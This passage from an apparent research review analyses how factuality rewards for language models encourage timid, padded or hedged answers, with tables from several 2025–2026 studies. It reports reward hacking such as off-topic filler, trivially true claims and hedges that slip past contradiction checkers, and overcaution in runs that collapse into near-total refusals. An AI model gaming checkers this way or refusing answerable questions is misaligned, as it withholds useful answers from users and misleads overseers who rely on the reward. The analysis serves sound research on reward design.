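All these results assume that the question fixes what the model must answer. When the model can choose what to claim, it can state its confidence honestly and still make timid claims. If a claim has probability p of being true and the model states p as its confidence, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the claim becomes certain, and RLCR's expected reward is p², which approaches 1. Under both, an empty claim that is sure to be true scores better than a useful one that might be false.

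When the model is 60% sure of the bridge's exact date and 90% sure of the year, giving only the year raises its expected reward from 0.60 to 0.90 under a binary reward, a gain of 0.30. Under RLCR, if the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward rises from 0.36 to 0.81, a gain of 0.45. So in this example, RLCR corrects the model's stated confidence but gives it a stronger incentive to be vague than the binary reward does.

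This happens whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because the gain from moving from p to a safer claim with probability p′ is

p′² − p² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p)

When a model is nearly certain that its claim is correct, the incentive to be vague is about twice as strong under RLCR as under a binary reward. In the revenue example, widening the claim from "80 to 120" to "above 50" gains less than 0.05 under the binary reward and about 0.09 under RLCR. A counterweight just strong enough to keep a model informative under a binary reward could therefore be too weak once a developer adds the Brier term.

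The effect reverses for claims that are probably false. Moving from a claim with a 10% probability of being true to one with a 30% probability raises the expected reward by 0.20 under a binary reward, but only by 0.08 under RLCR. But a model free to choose its claims is unlikely to stay in that range, because more probable claims earn more under either reward.

A different proper score wouldn't solve the problem. To prevent deliberate failure, Tan and colleagues require that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. That condition makes the model try its best on a fixed question, but it also means that a safer claim never earns less than a riskier one. Dropping the condition doesn't help, because the Brier score alone gives a perfect score both to truisms and to obvious falsehoods stated with zero confidence. If the reward depends only on the stated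 confidence and whether the claim was right, "7 November 1940" and "the twentieth century" are scored the same way when the model is equally sure of both. To favor the more informative claim, the reward must also depend on the claim's content.

The problem disappears if someone else chooses the event and the model supplies only a probability, as in most forecasting questions. The term p(1 − p) then depends on the event and the model's evidence, so the model can reduce it only by finding better evidence, not by changing the subject or widening a range.

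## Long answers checked claim by claim: fewer, vaguer or off-topic claims

A prompt such as "Tell me about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge" lets the model choose which claims to make, and nobody can list every correct answer in advance. Researchers therefore split the answer into single claims and check each one. In VeriScore, a system that several research groups use, a language model extracts the claims that someone could look up. The system then runs a web search for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it.

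Suppose the answer is "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge in Washington State that collapsed on 7 November 1940 in a wind of 80 miles an hour." It makes four claims, about the type of bridge, the state, the date and the wind. A search would support the first three but not the fourth, because the wind was about half that strong. Factual precision is S/T, where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports, so here it is 3/4, or 0.75.

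The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running many of its operations in parallel.

### What each score rewards

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so adding a claim raises expected precision only if the new claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already there. A model can therefore keep raising its expected precision by dropping its least certain claim, until only the one it is surest of remains.

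Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a smoothed version, S/(T + 1), to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The extra 1 also encourages detail, since an answer whose claims are all correct scores 0.5 with one claim and 0.91 with ten.

F1@K is a more deliberate counterweight. It combines precision with recall, which is S/K up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain:

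F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answer has no more than K correct claims, this simplifies to 2S/(T + K). The table applies the three scores to a model with five possible claims, which are 99%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% likely to be right. The model gives its surest claims first, and K is 5.

| Claims in the answer | Expected precision | Expected smoothed precision | Expected F1@5 |
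|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.99** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | **0.69** | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | **0.75** |

Precision is highest with one claim, smoothed precision with three, and F1@5 with all five, even though the fifth claim is more likely to be wrong than right. Until an answer has K correct claims, adding another raises F1@K on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. After that, recall can't rise and only precision matters. The choice of K therefore determines how many correct claims an answer can make before the score stops rewarding riskier additions and favors caution.

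Researchers usually set the K in F1@K to the median number of claims in a collection of models' answers, so K depends on which models they include. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same biographies with several values of K. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered an untrained model's score from 0.44 to 0.33. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider K semi-arbitrary, so they report the number of supported claims instead of F1@K.

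F1@K can also rise when a model gives fewer correct claims. With K at 20, an answer with 10 right and 20 wrong claims scores 0.40, while one with 8 right and 4 wrong scores 0.50. The second answer may well be better, but it has two fewer correct claims. To tell whether training made a model timid, evaluators have to check whether it gives fewer correct, relevant claims or has only dropped false ones.

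Even that count misses some vagueness, because "the bridge collapsed in the twentieth century" counts as one correct claim, just as the exact date would. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which studies answers written from retrieved documents, notes that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores. It filters out sentences that can be inferred from the question alone, which would exclude "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a bridge."

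Rewarding only coverage creates the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), models learned to exploit a reward for covering the points on a checklist. The paper then adds a precision term that requires each part of the answer to be correct and necessary.

### A precision reward that led to padding

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained it to imitate the most precise one. They then used GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, on about 4,000 other prompts. The full reward was

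S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and setting the weights λ and μ to zero removes the last two. The judge during training was a copy of the original 8-billion-parameter model. For the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts.

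| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
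| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The much shorter answers that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn of did not appear in this comparison. The model trained only for precision gave more supported claims than the original model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. The smoothing may be part of the reason, since it makes a single safe claim a poor choice.

GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute this to less relevant facts in the trained model's answers. The detail term made the problem worse because the model added correct but general statements that had less to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

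So the number of correct claims rose, but the table doesn't show how many of them were relevant. The win rate measures relevance only indirectly, because a judge may also dislike an answer's style or organization. Still, adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered the number of supported claims by only one per answer, which suggests that the precision-only model could have been more useful without giving many fewer facts.

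The detail term seems unlikely to account for eight extra supported claims per answer. At λ = 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims from 20 to 40 adds less than 0.007 to the reward, while winning the judge's preference adds 0.1. Some of the difference may therefore be chance variation between runs.

The clearest loss of correct claims came from the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Later training with outcome-based rewards for precision and relevance raised supported claims to 29.0.

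### One contradiction fails the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their all-or-nothing check binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The model Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer alongside passages from web pages the researchers collected beforehand. They tell the model that "omitting information is not a factual error".

They compared this with a graded reward from VeriScore, which they describe as the share of claims that the evidence supports. This makes it closer to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' precision-only reward than to their full one. The table shows the results for two models, with AlpacaEval again measuring general answer quality.

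| Model and training | Wrong claims in biographies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 76.2% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, graded reward | 51.7% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 81.9% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, graded reward | 61.1% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing reward | 46.5% | 43.0 |

The graded reward cut AlpacaEval scores by 12.5 points on the larger model but only 3.3 on the smaller one. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models exploited the reward by adding irrelevant facts or replacing informative details with high-level statements that were trivially true. In the 2026 version of the paper, they also mention models making fewer claims. The irrelevant facts match the padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw. The trivially true statements are timid in the strict sense if the model could have given the details.

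The all-or-nothing reward more than halved the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies but removed almost no correct ones. Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. The evaluation checked every claim against passages about the person, so general facts about, for example, their profession were less likely to count as correct. This is the best evidence that training on outcomes can shorten answers without making them timid. It isn't quite conclusive, because a similar number of correct claims could still include fewer specific ones.

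About five wrong claims per biography is still a lot for a model trained to avoid any error. The reward penalizes only contradictions, while the evaluation counts a claim as wrong if the passages don't support it, so some of these claims would not have been penalized during training.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards that lie between the two designs.

- One gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore's result was above 0.5. It remained sensitive to the style of the answer.
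- Another used the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements.
- The last had Qwen3-32B rate the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that this checker preferred.

All three led to worse general quality than Binary RAR, so neither a two-valued reward nor judging the answer as a whole was enough by itself.

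The short, uninformative answers described earlier came from a separate test with a weak KL penalty, and the paper doesn't name the model used. It was probably Qwen3-4B, because the penalty that fixed the problem is the one Chen, Asai and colleagues used for that model in their main runs. If so, the weaker penalty was enough to prevent such answers in Qwen3-8B but not in Qwen3-4B.

### What the abstentions cost

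Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested how often Binary RAR leads a model to say "I don't know". They used PopQA, which has short questions about people, places and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. We can work out how often Qwen3-8B was right, was wrong or said "I don't know" from its error rates and its accuracy on attempted questions.

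| Test | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The model lost 2.4 percentage points of right answers on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA, but avoided far more wrong ones. When told to guess, the trained model got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA. The answers it had withheld would therefore have been right about 5% of the time on PopQA and 17% on GPQA. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would be right 25% of the time, so the model was withholding very little knowledge.

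This result is better than one would expect from a reward with a 100% confidence threshold. The trained model still answered 45% of the PopQA questions and was wrong on more than half of those, so training evidently stopped far short of the behavior the reward favors most. More training, or a weaker pull towards the original model, might have produced much more abstention.

### Does the benefit hold up elsewhere?

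In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with both the VeriScore and the all-or-nothing rewards. Their version of the VeriScore reward included the terms for detail and relevance. They measured F1@K, here multiplied by 100, on five sets of prompts.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
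| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model improved clearly, but Qwen3-8B hardly changed, with its score on biographies going from 39.9 to 40.1. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues. The change they reported, from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6, should raise F1@20 from about 35 to 51. The two groups used different evaluations and may have trained for different lengths of time, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that training doesn't automatically remove false claims while keeping correct ones.

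Luo and colleagues also tested models trained to abstain. Qwen3-8B's average score fell to 30.2, because refusing a request for a long answer removes all the correct claims along with the wrong ones.

Their own method lets the model discard smaller pieces by labeling each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writing an answer that relies on the reliable steps. The researchers teach it to do this with examples, not a reward. Qwen3-8B's F1 rose to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a larger model as a teacher. Its answers became 63% shorter. When the researchers switched labels from reliable to unreliable, answers became shorter still, and the opposite switch made them longer. So the labels control how much the model says, but the model may have dropped some correct claims even though its F1 rose.

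### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for making models more factual, applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models on the same questions. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers or sentences that a checker has marked as better or worse. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers. The fifth, which they call FactGRPO, is the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They did not include Binary RAR.

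A language model also judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. This separates the correct claims a reader would want from the correct but off-topic ones in 490 biographies. The figures are averages per biography.

| Method | Correct and relevant | Correct but off-topic | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.6 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| FLAME | 9.7 | 0.9 | 12.9 |
| FactAlign | 10.4 | 1.3 | 15.4 |
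| KnowRL | 10.0 | 1.3 | 18.5 |
| FactGRPO | 9.0 | 1.1 | 15.3 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

None of the methods increased the number of correct, relevant claims. FLAME removed some false claims but also lost a modest number of correct ones. FactGRPO lost 1.6 correct, relevant claims while barely reducing the unsupported ones, so by this measure it did worse than the original model.

Even so, FactGRPO's F1@20 for relevant claims rose by 0.017, the only statistically significant gain in the study apart from one caused by FAITH's extremely short answers. Recall stops counting at 20 correct claims per answer, which helps explain the gain. It fell only from 0.434 to 0.423, or about 0.2 claims per answer on average. The rest of the loss must have come from biographies with more than 20 correct, relevant claims, where F1@20 doesn't count the extra claims.

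The reward probably did not cause the loss. Supported claims had already fallen from 12.0 to 10.3 per biography after the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning, they were at 10.1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar drop in their supervised stage, followed by a recovery. Amatya and colleagues, who found no such recovery, ran only about a tenth as many reinforcement learning steps and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They say their result tests the smaller training budget, not the full method.

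### Filler instead of "I don't know"

Correct but off-topic claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler, appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When they asked an early version of the model about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and listed some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term.

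When the model knows nothing about a person, filler earns the most reward. An answer that only admits ignorance contains no claims, so its precision term is 0/(0 + 1), or zero. Invented details about the designer would probably fail the check, while general facts about gardening would pass. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, too little to make up the difference.

Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, and they show that answers with more filler tend to earn higher rewards. But their figures don't show that their short training run caused the filler. The original model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. On a second set of prompts, Alpaca-Fact, filler increased only from about 4.0 claims to 4.4.

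FAITH's very short answers also began before reinforcement learning, in a supervised stage that uses short reference answers to trivia questions. Average biography length fell from 274 words to 3 in that stage and stayed at 3 afterwards. These biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims, yet they had the highest precision of all the methods, at 37%. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 10% counting answers with no claims as zero, but 78% excluding them. A developer who looked only at the 78% figure would choose a model that tells readers almost nothing.

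### KnowRL's collapse into refusals

KnowRL's reward includes 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above two thirds.

In four of the five training runs that Amatya and colleagues describe, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. This is clear timidity, because a model that refuses this often also gives almost no right answers. In the fifth run, refusals stayed near 0.2%. That run began with a supervised stage and used a low learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Runs with only one of these features still ended with the model refusing nearly every question.

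The model in the fifth run kept answering, although refusing would have earned more than its average reward of about −0.64. This is probably because the supervised stage had made refusals rare. In one test, it cut them from 22.7% of questions to 3.7%. Training then had few refusals to reinforce, and small updates over only 150 steps gave them little chance to become common. If so, longer training with the same reward could still end in collapse.

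The model that KnowRL's developers released also refuses often. On 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% after training. The developers' measure of accuracy leaves out refusals, so its rise from 2.0% to 5.7% doesn't mean that the model knew more. The number of right answers fell from nine to two. By the measure used for PopQA above, the model was not especially timid, because it attempted about 414 fewer questions but gave only seven fewer right answers.

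On SimpleQA, by contrast, FactGRPO declined to answer 41% of questions, down from 81% for the original model, but right answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change, too, had already happened in the supervised stage.

### When the checker rejects true claims

All these counts treat a claim as false if the checker finds no support for it. Amatya and colleagues tested this assumption by having two people label 300 claims independently. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. Roughly a third of the rejected claims in this sample therefore had support. Similarly, the relevance judge was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true amount of filler is probably smaller than the table suggests.

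Measured precision also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Only about two fifths of the claims that passed the first check also passed the second, and FactGRPO's precision went from slightly below the original model's to significantly above it.

A reward that relies on such a checker encourages the model to drop true claims that are hard to confirm. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a detail, but the evidence confirms only half of the true details of that kind. The claim would then pass 45% of the time, so under a precision reward, including it would lower the expected score of any answer whose other claims pass more often than that on average. Evaluating the trained model with a similar checker would hide the loss, because the checker would usually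 have counted the dropped detail as false.

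## How checkers treat hedging words

A model can drop a doubtful claim, make it vaguer, or keep it and add a hedge. "The bridge may have collapsed on 3 March 1938" still gives the reader a wrong date, but whether the model loses reward for it depends on how the checker treats "may".

### One sentence and three checkers

The table shows how three kinds of checker would judge four versions of this claim if they read each one literally. The first extracts the claims that someone could look up and searches for support, as VeriScore does. The second looks only for contradictions, as in Binary RAR. The third compares the answer with a reference answer, here 7 November 1940.

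| Version | Extracts claims | Looks for contradictions | Has a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It collapsed on 3 March 1938" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "It may have collapsed on 3 March 1938" | No score | Passes | Wrong |
| "It collapsed on 3 March 1938 or 7 November 1940" | Correct | Passes | Depends on the instructions |
| "Reports suggest that it collapsed on 3 March 1938" | Wrong | Passes | Wrong |

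"May have collapsed" states only a possibility, so the checker that extracts claims has nothing to look up. "Reports suggest" is a claim about reports, and a search would find none with that date. But a page with the true date doesn't strictly contradict either sentence, so both pass the contradiction check. The "or" version is true because one of its two dates is right.

A model can also lose credit by hedging. If it writes "may have collapsed on 7 November 1940", the extracting checker still doesn't score the claim, so the answer has one fewer supported claim.

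Real checkers are usually language models, and they don't always take hedging words into account. If a model says an event "may" have happened on a certain date, an extractor might drop the "may" and check the date as if the model had stated it flatly. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, most hedges don't affect the grade. A correct date counts as correct even if the model adds that it isn't sure, and a wrong date counts as wrong however tentatively the model gives it.

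These differences change which behavior training rewards. Take the earlier example of a model with five claims that are 99%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% likely to be right. If the extracting checker leaves out hedged claims, hedging a claim has the same effect on the score as dropping it. A precision reward therefore favors hedging every claim except the surest, while F1@5 favors stating all five flatly.

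If a contradiction check fails a whole answer for one contradicted claim but always passes hedged claims, an answer with five unhedged claims passes only 18% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Hedging the two least certain claims raises the pass rate to 75%, and hedging all five raises it to 100%.

A checker that ignores hedges can still discourage them. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Three of its four unhedged answers are right, but only one of its four hedged answers is. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the unhedged answers average +0.5 and the hedged ones −0.5. Training then makes hedges rarer because the model used them honestly, on the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

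### A caption reward that counts hedges as errors

*ClaimDiff-RL*, published in May 2026, addresses hedging directly. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model that reads images, to imitate long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for 2 million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 of those images, with eight captions per image.

Gemini 3 Pro also acts as the judge. It compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The reference can be wrong too, so the judge records errors on both sides and rates them as minor, medium or major. The main version of the reward is

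reward = ½ − ½ × (model's weighted errors − reference's weighted errors) / (largest weight × number of differences)

with the fraction limited to between −1 and 1. Another version leaves out the reference's errors and subtracts only the model's own from a maximum of 1.

The researchers compared this with a simpler reward, in which the judge gives the whole caption a score from 0 to 10. Models trained on that score quickly made fewer false claims, but their captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption.

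On Capability, a test of how well captions cover details such as colors and numbers of objects, the average score was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 67.9 when the reward was an overall score based on a reference, and to 65.8 when the overall score was given without one. It rose to 71.5 with the main ClaimDiff reward.

The prompts for the overall score instructed the judge to penalize strategic hedging when the image was clear, but this didn't prevent timid content. They also instructed it to penalize false claims more than omissions, which probably encouraged the model to say less. A judge without a reference also misses many omissions. On the same set of captions, the judge found 0.80 missing facts per caption with a reference and 0.44 without.

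Developers can choose how cautious the model becomes by adjusting the weights in the ClaimDiff reward. False claims normally count as major errors, with a default weight of 1.6, and omissions as medium errors, with a default weight of 1.25. If a detail has a probability p of being right, naming it brings an average penalty of 1.6 × (1 − p), while leaving it out brings a penalty of 1.25 if the judge notices. Naming it is better when p is above about 22%. The table gives this rough threshold and the average number of errors per caption for each set of weights the researchers tried.

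| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Name a detail if its chance of being right exceeds | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The captions became more cautious as the threshold rose, as one would expect.

The judge's instructions also cover hedges. If the image clearly shows a navy coat, "navy or black" and "possibly navy" are both errors. If the image itself is ambiguous, the hedge may be acceptable. Under the prompt, an unwarranted hedge is grouped with errors such as a wrong color, so it would normally receive the full 1.6 penalty. An unhedged guess receives a smaller penalty on average, however unsure the model is.

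A separate penalty counts hedging phrases without looking at the image:

new reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × excess hedges)

The excess is the number of hedging phrases beyond an allowance of one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption is allowed two, so one with seven has five too many and keeps about 61% of its reward. The list of hedging phrases includes "possibly", "seems", "approximately", "hard to tell" and choices between two visual details. It also includes "around", which in a caption often describes where people are standing, so a simple word match could penalize sentences without a hedge.

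If the judge finds no differences between a caption and the reference, the caption gets a neutral reward. Without this rule, a caption too vague to contradict the reference would get the maximum reward of 1 under the version that counts only the model's errors.

*ClaimDiff-RL* mainly guards against hedging but measures it once. Hedging phrases made up 0.89% of the words with the counting penalty and 1.75% without it. In a 200-word caption, that is about two hedges instead of three or four, which is close to the free allowance. False claims and missing facts hardly changed.

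This shows that the penalty works, but not that the reward caused the hedging. The paper gives no rate for the model before reinforcement learning or for the models trained on an overall score. The judge also treated unwarranted hedges as errors in both runs, so neither run shows what a reward without such a rule would do.

### Counting hedges before and after training

The clearest evidence that training can increase hedging comes from preferences, not verified outcomes. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers to questions about images and changed only their style, turning "there is" into "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three judges, recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored the new versions higher, by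 about 0.2 points on average. Since the edits combined hedges with stock openings, the test can't separate their effects.

Liang and colleagues looked at answer pairs in which language models had marked the better answer. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges per answer as before, and "seems to be" became about four times as common. Longer answers could account for part of the increase.

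Judges can also favor vague content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote specific and vague versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. Reward models' rankings differed from those of the majority of human raters on more than half of these pairs, and favored the vague answer much more often. They suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who labeled the training data may have penalized them less.

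*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that, in data developers use for preference training, human raters were biased against answers that express uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that such wording affected the verdicts of all five LLM judges it tested. When one answer used words that strengthen certainty, the judges more often chose the neutrally worded alternative. More capable judges were less easily swayed, so whether a judge prefers hedged or confident answers probably depends on the judge and the task.

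The closest counts of hedging words under outcome-verified rewards come from mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on problems with known answers. In one comparison, expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe" and "wait" rose from 21.4 per response before training to 24.4 after. These words became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and in Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, but less common in Qwen3-8B with thinking on, which had used them most before training.

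Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, started from the same DeepSeek model but found that GRPO sharply reduced self-correcting phrases such as "let me reconsider". A length limit may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues capped training responses at about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while Kim and colleagues allowed about 20,000. The original model used about 13,000 on difficult problems, so the tighter limit would favor responses with less second-guessing.

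Both studies count words in the reasoning that precedes an answer. A "maybe" there can lead the model to check a step. The final answer to a math problem is a number, so it contains no hedging words. These counts therefore don't show how the models would word a claim to a reader.

Two further studies find that outcome rewards make models more decisive, but neither counts hedging words. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had models bet on whether a key or a hammer would work next. Before training on outcomes, the models put 22% of the bet on the hammer after a usually reliable key had failed once, close to the correct probability of 21%. After training, they put only 10% on it, because the key was still the better choice.

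*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures the gap in probability between a model's preferred answer and the alternatives. In one family of models, one class of confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% during supervised training, before any reinforcement learning. Training with verifiable rewards then widened the gap further.

None of these studies isolates the effect of outcome-verified rewards on the hedges that readers see. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different checker. One checker would ignore hedges, another would leave hedged claims unscored, and a third would count hedged claims as errors. The test would then compare how firmly each copy states its claims with its confidence in them.

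Counting hedging words would not be enough to detect genuine doubt, because a model can learn to write "perhaps" as a habit of style. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier computational work on hedging does not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine doubt.

### Forecasts that cannot fail

People also use words that no outcome can prove wrong. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 Kent's office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what odds this meant, Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

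Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. The phrase had let them sign the same estimate while disagreeing about what it meant. No attack came in 1951, but neither outcome could have shown the estimate to be wrong.

Kent proposed giving hedging words agreed probabilities. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. Some colleagues resisted the idea.

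The psychologist Philip Tetlock had the same problem when he tried to score experts. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, discusses a 2010 open letter in which economists and commentators warned that the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases would "risk currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years, but the signers who replied to reporters in 2014 stood by the letter. Because it gave no date, inflation rate or probability, they could always argue that the risk had been real or that the inflation was still to come. Tetlock avoids this in his forecasting tournaments by asking for numerical probabilities of precisely defined events with deadlines.

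Hedging gives a language model the same protection if a contradiction check accepts claims that use "may". Training reinforces whatever wording passes, so the model can learn to hedge without wanting to avoid blame.

### The cost of penalizing every hedge

Penalizing every hedge to discourage timid answers also penalizes honest doubt. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for an answer that matches the reference and deducts 0.1 for a hedge. A model with a 10% chance of being right then averages 0.10 for a flat guess and zero for a hedged one. It scores higher by sounding certain, so the reader sees the same wording at 10% confidence as at 99%.

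Penalizing only unwarranted hedges is better, but it requires a standard for which hedges are warranted. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* goes by what the image clearly shows. If a weaker model can't tell navy from black in that image, "navy or black" accurately reflects its uncertainty. That answer isn't timid by this report's definition, but the reward treats it as an error. The same happens whenever the judge has better evidence than the model, as a checker that has the correct answer normally does.

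Kim and colleagues penalized a DeepSeek model for using any of ten words in its reasoning, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". Whenever the model wrote one of them, training lowered that word's probability, even if the final answer was right. Responses became shorter and the model solved fewer problems. The words had tended to appear at points of real uncertainty, where the model's next-word probabilities were much more spread out than average. Removing a hedge from a final answer wouldn't damage the reasoning in this way, but it could hide similar uncertainty from the reader.

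A more selective approach ties each hedge to a level of confidence, much as Kent proposed. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by using training examples instead of a reward. In one version, the wording moves from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite" as the model's confidence rises. On PopQA, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.80 for how well its wording matched its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match. A different set of words gave 0.78, so the choice of words seems to matter little as long as the model uses them consistently.

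A checker could also use such a scale. If "probable" stands for 75%, the checker can apply the Brier score to the word as it would to a number, and a model that writes "probable" when it is 95% sure loses expected reward for being too timid.

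## Models trained to forecast real events

A model has much less room to be timid when it answers a forecasting question. Someone else chooses the event and the deadline, for example by asking whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. The model states a probability, and a program computes the reward once the outcome is known. The model can't choose a safer event or hedge with "may", but it can still move its forecast towards 50% or the base rate.

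These two kinds of shading can move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose a third of events of some kind happen, but the evidence about one of them supports a forecast of 40%. Shading towards 50% raises the forecast, while shading towards the base rate lowers it. The expected Brier reward is highest for a forecast of 40%, so in theory training should remove both kinds of shading.

### The early complaint about hedging

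In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues observed that their model tended to hedge its forecasts, and they linked this to safety training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the earlier system worked. A language model wrote search queries, the system retrieved and ranked news from before the question's date, and the model then made a forecast from the best articles.

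The link to safety training is plausible, because that training teaches chat models to sound careful and doesn't check their probabilities against events. But a model that found little useful evidence would also, correctly, keep its probabilities near the middle.

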